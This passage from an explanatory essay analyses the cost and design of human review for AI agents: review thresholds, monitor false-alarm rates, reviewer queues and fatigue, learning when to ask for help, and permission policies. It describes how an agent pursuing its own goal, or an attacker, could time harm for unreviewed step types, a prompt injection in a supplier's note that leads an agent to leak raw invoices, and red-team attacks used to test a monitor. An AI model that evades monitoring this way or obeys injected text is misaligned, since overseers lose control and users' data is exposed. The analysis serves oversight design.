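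After one small model was trained to write out the cost calculation, its decisions were almost perfect, but only when the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made up an estimate and decided correctly about 84% of the time. Rare, expensive harms require far more precise estimates than these tests did. If a review costs $1 and a mistake costs $10,000, the threshold for skipping review is 99.99% accuracy, and an agent would have to distinguish a one-in-5,000 risk from a one-in-20,000 risk.

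The rule also treats each step separately, although an unreviewed mistake can spoil later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of this, with invented numbers. If a share $a$ of actions goes unreviewed, the expected cost per action is

$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

where $c_r$ is the cost of a review, $h$ is now the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when $h$ exceeds $c_r$ and nothing otherwise. If $\beta$ is 1.5 and $h$ is 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The model assumes that all actions look alike and that reviewers catch every error. Selective review can do better than this only if something distinguishes the dangerous actions.

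### A million tool calls a day

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and its reviewers need one minute for each call they review. The table shows how many eight-hour shifts it would take to review different sets of calls, using the false-positive rates of the two stages of Anthropic's automated check.

| What the reviewers read | Calls a day | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1,000,000 | 2,083 |
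| Every irreversible call (0.8%) | 8,000 | 17 |
| False alarms from the quick check (8.5%) | 85,000 | 177 |
| False alarms from the full check (0.4%) | 4,000 | 8 |

Suppose 100 of the million calls are dangerous. The full check misses 17% of dangerous calls, so 17 go ahead unread and 83 reach the reviewers, along with about 4,000 false alarms. About one in 49 flagged calls is dangerous.

The totals are only illustrative because the rates come from different settings. The 0.8% comes from companies using Anthropic's public API, the false-positive rates from coding by Anthropic's own employees, and the miss rate from 52 selected actions. The minute per review and the 100 dangerous calls are assumptions. The row for irreversible calls also assumes that they can be identified perfectly, and nobody knows how many of the 100 dangerous calls would be among them.

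The number of the 83 that the reviewers would stop depends partly on what they see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt took a median of 16 seconds and wrongly approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a statement of the action's effects took a median of 33 seconds and wrongly approved 24%.

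At those rates, reviewers would stop 37 of the 83 dangerous calls with the ordinary prompt and 63 with the fuller one. At the rate of Anthropic's testers, they would stop 11. The fuller prompt would take about two and a half more shifts a day, which is modest extra work for stopping 26 more dangerous calls. But it would also raise the number of harmless calls that reviewers refuse from about 330 to 570. Real reviewers might not expect trouble as the volunteers did, since half of the volunteers' requests were bad, compared with 2% of the flagged calls here.

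If the check blocked every call it flagged, it would stop all 83 dangerous calls among them without any reviewers. A person who reviews only blocked calls and can release them cannot stop any more dangerous calls, and each wrong approval lets one through. This review helps only by releasing the 4,000 harmless calls, and an agent can often find another way to do what those calls would have done. Human review would add more safety among the calls that the check allows, but only about one in 59,000 of those is dangerous.

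### Queues and tired reviewers

Counting shifts also understates the staff needed, because calls don't arrive at convenient times. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) divides the cost of sending a task to a person into a fixed labour cost and a congestion cost that rises faster and faster as the queue grows. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, uses the standard formula for a queue with $k$ reviewers. The average wait is

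$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{k\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which calls arrive, $\mu$ is the rate at which one reviewer handles them, and $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that a new call finds everyone busy.

Spread over 24 hours, the flagged calls in the example arrive at about 2.8 a minute, so three reviewers could just keep up. If the calls arrive at random and review times vary as the formula assumes, the average wait is about five and a half minutes. Adding a fourth reviewer cuts the wait to 23 seconds but raises the daily total from nine shifts to 12. An office whose agents do most of their work in the afternoon would need more reviewers.

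A review is useless if it comes after the action can no longer be undone. *SARC* therefore requires the system to refuse an action when no one can review it in time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that monitoring cannot prevent an instantaneous, irreversible act, so delay is sometimes a safeguard as well as a drawback. For example, holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives a reviewer a chance to stop one.

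Reviewers also have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 39% of dangerous actions through. The best result came from sending 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through. These figures follow from an assumed fatigue curve and 125 deliberately difficult actions, so they don't show how much a real company should review.

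At one call a minute, a reviewer in the example would handle 480 calls a day and, if the simulated curve held, spend about four-fifths of the shift at its floor. Limiting each reviewer to 50 calls a day would take 82 people instead of nine, although they could do other work for the rest of the day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting such limits, and slowing the agents or pausing the less important ones when the queue exceeds the limits.

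### Why the cost still grows with volume

Reviewing a fixed share of steps reduces the review work by a constant factor. In the example, reading only what the full check flags takes about 1/245 as much reviewer time as reading everything. If the company then runs ten times as many agents, it gets ten times as many false alarms and needs about 85 reviewer shifts a day.

To keep the number of reviewers constant, the check's false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to 0.04% without it missing a larger share of dangerous calls. Even then, it would miss 170 dangerous calls a day instead of 17. Waymo has a similar problem. It has one remote worker for every 43 cars, so a fleet ten times as large would need ten times the staff unless each car needed less help.

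Paying for each review may still be reasonable if every tool call earns money, but it becomes harder to justify if agents get cheaper while reviewers' pay stays the same. Reviewing 0.4% of calls at $1 per review adds 0.4 cents to the average call. That is 4% of the running cost if a call costs ten cents to run, but four times the running cost if it costs a tenth of a cent.

### Harm that is hard to average

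The review rule needs an estimate of $h$, and a heavy tail makes the average harm hard to estimate. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 harmful calls cost $100 to fix and one costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100, but a company that has recorded 200 harmful calls has an 82% chance of having seen only calls that cost $100.

If a review costs $1 and stops half of all harmful calls, that company would conclude that a review is worth paying for only when the chance of harm is above 2%. The correct threshold is 0.02%. About 2% of the flagged calls in the staffing example are dangerous, so the company would think each review barely worth its $1 cost, when it is actually worth about $100. The check misses 17 dangerous calls each day, and about once every two months one of them would cause $10 million in harm.

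A low miss rate is therefore less reassuring when harm has a heavy tail. If the check recognises large and small harms equally well, catching 83% of dangerous calls prevents 83% of the harm on average. In any given year, though, the total harm depends mostly on whether the check misses one of the few very expensive calls. Reviewers can treat every call that touches a live database as if it were the $10 million case, but this gives up some of the savings from selective review.

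### Asking for help less and less often

The cost would grow more slowly if agents needed less help as they gained experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, an agent faces one situation after another and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. If $\mu_t$ is the chance that step $t$ avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, the chance of getting through $T$ steps is

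$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

The agent should do almost as well as the mentor while consulting the mentor on a shrinking share of steps. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, so it can learn only from the mentor.

In general, no agent can do this. The proof divides all possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the next, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections.

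For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, and a wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million steps, an agent that has asked about only 1,000 of them guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows the safe action everywhere is certain to avoid it.

The guarantee is possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. Before acting, it looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If none is similar enough to the current one, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random, which lets it correct policies that are wrong in situations that seem familiar.

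In a follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions can change their environment permanently. The upper limit on the share of steps that need help shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this is about 3% after a million steps when $n$ is 1, and 53% when $n$ is 10. To halve the share, the agent needs 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. This is a worst-case limit, and a real agent might need much less help. But even in one dimension the total number of questions keeps growing, by a factor of about 5.6 for every tenfold increase in steps.

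The guarantees also depend on several assumptions that may fail for language-model agents. The mentor has to act safely almost all the time, because the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor. A mentor who misses most dangerous commands would be a poor teacher. However, the mentor in the model chooses an action instead of approving the agent's choice, so there is probably less opportunity to click "yes" out of habit.

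An action that is safe in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones, but a command that deletes a test database may differ by only one word from one that deletes the live database. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good description of the two situations places them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it does need a detector for unfamiliar situations. An agent that overlooks the second configuration file in the README run has no such detector.

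When no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent for which doing nothing is always safe, while acting brings either a limited gain or a loss with no upper limit. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts at the first opportunity can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is unfamiliar, a cautious agent never learns, because doing nothing doesn't reveal what acting would have brought. A company whose agent declines too often has to give the work back to people.

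### Reviewing actions, plans, samples and outcomes

Reviewers can read a run's plan or finished result instead of its individual actions. Suppose the million daily calls belong to 25,000 runs of 40 calls each, and that reading a plan or result takes two minutes, which is only a guess.

| What the reviewers read | Reviews a day | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged by the full check | 4,083 | 9 |
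| A random 1% of actions | 10,000 | 21 |
| 30% of finished results | 7,500 | 31 |
| Every plan | 25,000 | 104 |

Reviewing flagged actions requires the least human time and can stop an action before it takes effect, but a reviewer may be unable to judge an action without its history. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. When the agent asks permission to send that file, the request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary.

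A full log of the run reduced wrong approvals from 55% to 32.5% but raised the median time to 39 seconds. The statement of consequences reduced wrong approvals to 24%. That further improvement could be due to chance, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either display.

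Plans take longer to review in total, but they show what a run is meant to achieve, and Claude Code users reject them far more often than they reject individual actions. However, a plan can't reveal a choice the agent hasn't yet discovered, as happened in the README run.

Users can also decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

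| | Approve every action | A model decides which to ask about | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules saved little because people chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules instead of committing themselves. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The model, by contrast, had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people still approved 46% of them, so better recognition alone would not have helped there. But some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a lapse of attention.

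Random sampling is better for measuring a problem than for preventing harm. A random 1% of the company's calls would include about one of the 100 dangerous ones, and reviewers might see it only after it had done damage. Sampling is also a slow way to check what the filter misses. If reviewers read 10,000 of the calls it allowed and found nothing wrong, then by the 3/n rule the filter could still be missing up to about 300 calls a day. Planting known errors, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, measures the reviewers' miss rate much faster.

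Outcome review works well when a wrong result does no harm before someone reads it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in each answer, and a clinician would review the less certain answers.

GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly without help, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The two made almost the same number of mistakes, so the difference probably comes from how well each agent's confidence separated its wrong answers from its right ones. On 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5.

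Reviewers of finished work can also miss errors that cause no visible failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident in their checks but missed such errors because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular mistake.

### Agents and attackers that choose their moment

A company that uses its past errors to choose which steps to review assumes that future errors will resemble them. This is reasonable for accidents, although a new model or tool can change where they happen. It is much less reasonable if an attacker, or an agent pursuing its own goal, can choose when to act. Either could avoid review by causing harm in a kind of step that isn't reviewed because it has never caused trouble before.

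The theoretical guarantees have the same difficulty. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove one version of their result under a weaker condition on the mentor's policy, but it assumes that no adversary can pick the exact situations the agent meets. Another version allows such an adversary but needs a stricter condition on the policy. The researchers leave open whether the weaker condition would be enough in that case.

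Anthropic has tested its automated check against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding runs and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the check. On a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, but the test doesn't show how well the new version would work against an attacker who kept adapting to it.

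Adding some random review gives every kind of step a chance of being inspected. If reviewers read a random 1% of all calls, they have a 63% chance of reading at least one instance of a harmful action that an agent repeats 100 times, but only a 1% chance of reading one that it takes once.
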